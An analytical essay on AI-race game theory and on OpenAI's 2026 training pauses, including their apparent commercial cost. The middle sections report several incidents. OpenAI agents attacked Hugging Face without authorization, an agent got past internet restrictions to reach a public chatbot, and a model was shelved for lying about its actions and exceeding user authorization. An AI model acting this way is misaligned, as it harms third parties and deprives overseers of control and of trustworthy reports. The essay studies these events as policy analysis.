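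### The size of the winner's advantage

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that even an enormous shared danger may not slow a race. Suppose whoever deploys an advanced AI system first creates a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs both players 1,000. If the system is safe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. A player that goes first expects to lose 230, but a player that lets its rival go first expects to lose 300. The catastrophe adds 300 to the expected loss in both cases, so the choice depends only on the prize, and making the catastrophe worse does not change it.

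If the players had to share the prize equally, each would lose 265 on average no matter who went first, so neither would have a reason to hurry. Tan therefore suggests sharing the prize, for example through agreements that require a winner to distribute part of an exceptionally large profit.

The danger cancels out only because the rival is certain to go ahead. If the rival would wait too, waiting avoids the expected loss of 300. That certainty is the main difference from *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop as well. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before a race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can hold when the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. So whether danger deters a race depends heavily on whether a player thinks it can still influence its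 rival.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If a race ends without catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if that advantage is 1.

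A simplified version shows how this advantage affects the choice. Suppose the states are equally capable, and a state that races while the other pauses always wins. If the winner's advantage is 1, a state that keeps a mutual pause has an expected payoff of 0.5, because each is equally likely to win eventually. A state that breaks the pause has an expected payoff of 0.85 minus 15 percent of the harm from a catastrophe. Keeping the pause is better only if a catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, that threshold falls to 1.3. At 0.3 or less, a state has no reason to break the pause even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

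Roussel and colleagues find that when states are unequal, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake. A pause by the leader alone is therefore weak evidence that its rival will follow. The states in this model compete for power as well as money, so its thresholds don't predict what a company would do. But a company that expects to keep a good share of the market after coming second has the same reason to be patient.

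### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the late summer and autumn of 2026. During a hacking test that summer, hundreds of its AI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorization. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company planned to delay the model.

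OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said that tightening security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either.

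A broader pause began after September 20, when an agent in a training task got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that training run for good. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The work resumed on October 1 with new safeguards, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*.

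While that pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the pause did not cover and that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorized. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

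If he was right, OpenAI may have lost very little by shelving the model. A model that lies to customers and uses tools without permission could lose business for its developer, so an ordinary software company might have made the same decision. The pauses in training are better evidence of a willingness to lose ground in the capability race, because they delayed models that customers had not yet seen.

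OpenAI's rivals gave it little sign that they would slow down in return. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, citing the case of one developer pausing alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's haste.

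Anthropic also released Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. A launch on the same day was probably already in preparation, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic responded. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argued that Anthropic could now hold back its strongest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. By November both companies had released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

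Rivals had little chance to reciprocate the August pause, because OpenAI seems to have announced it only after it had ended. The September pause became public while it was in force, but only 11 days passed between the incident and the restart. Neither pause is a good test of *Racing to Ruin*, in which firms stop permanently and a rival has time to respond. The pauses show that a developer can accept some delay without a binding agreement, although Gan's model suggests that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

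### Spending in October 2026

Kharazian reports that Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1 percent in October, compared with 0.5 percent for Anthropic's. This fits a product market in which a developer loses little from a short delay. If customers had moved all their work to whoever had the newest model, OpenAI's revenue should have fallen sharply.

But customers had little reason to leave. They could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when OpenAI shelved its successor. The August pause was also unlikely to affect October's sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. A developer can keep releasing nearly finished models for months before customers notice that it has slowed its research.

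The growth figures also don't show what OpenAI would have sold without the delay. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised October's growth to 5 percent, shelving it cost OpenAI nearly 3 percent of a month's sales to Ramp's customers, but if its faults would have driven customers away, shelving it saved money. A difference of 1.6 percentage points between two companies in one month is too small to distinguish these possibilities, especially when 1 percent of firms provide most of the revenue.

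Customer numbers are weak evidence of a longer-lasting loss. The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI stayed flat in October, while Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points and SpaceXAI's by 2.2. If OpenAI missed new customers because of the delay, and those customers become attached to another supplier, OpenAI could lose their business for years. But SpaceXAI's popular new products could explain its gain just as well, and many of its new customers may be paying OpenAI too.

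A six-month delay would be much harder to withstand. If OpenAI depends on recent models as heavily as Anthropic does, it would be left selling mostly models as old as those that bring in very little money today. The loss would probably grow much faster than the length of the delay, because customers who can ignore a rival's lead for a month have more reason to switch when they expect it to last.

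Sales figures also leave out any loss in the capability contest. If the two pauses delayed OpenAI's arrival by the full 25 or so days, the chance of winning for a developer in its position in Gan's model would fall from 33.3 to about 32 percent. For an illustrative prize of $1 trillion, that is an expected loss of about $14 billion. The true delay was probably shorter, because much of OpenAI's work continued.

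Permanent safeguards could slow OpenAI more than either pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In Gan's model, if all of a developer's research needed that much more computing power, an 18-month takeoff would last about 19 months. The developer's chance of winning would fall by nearly 2 percentage points, unless the monitoring also prevented incidents that would have forced it to stop again.
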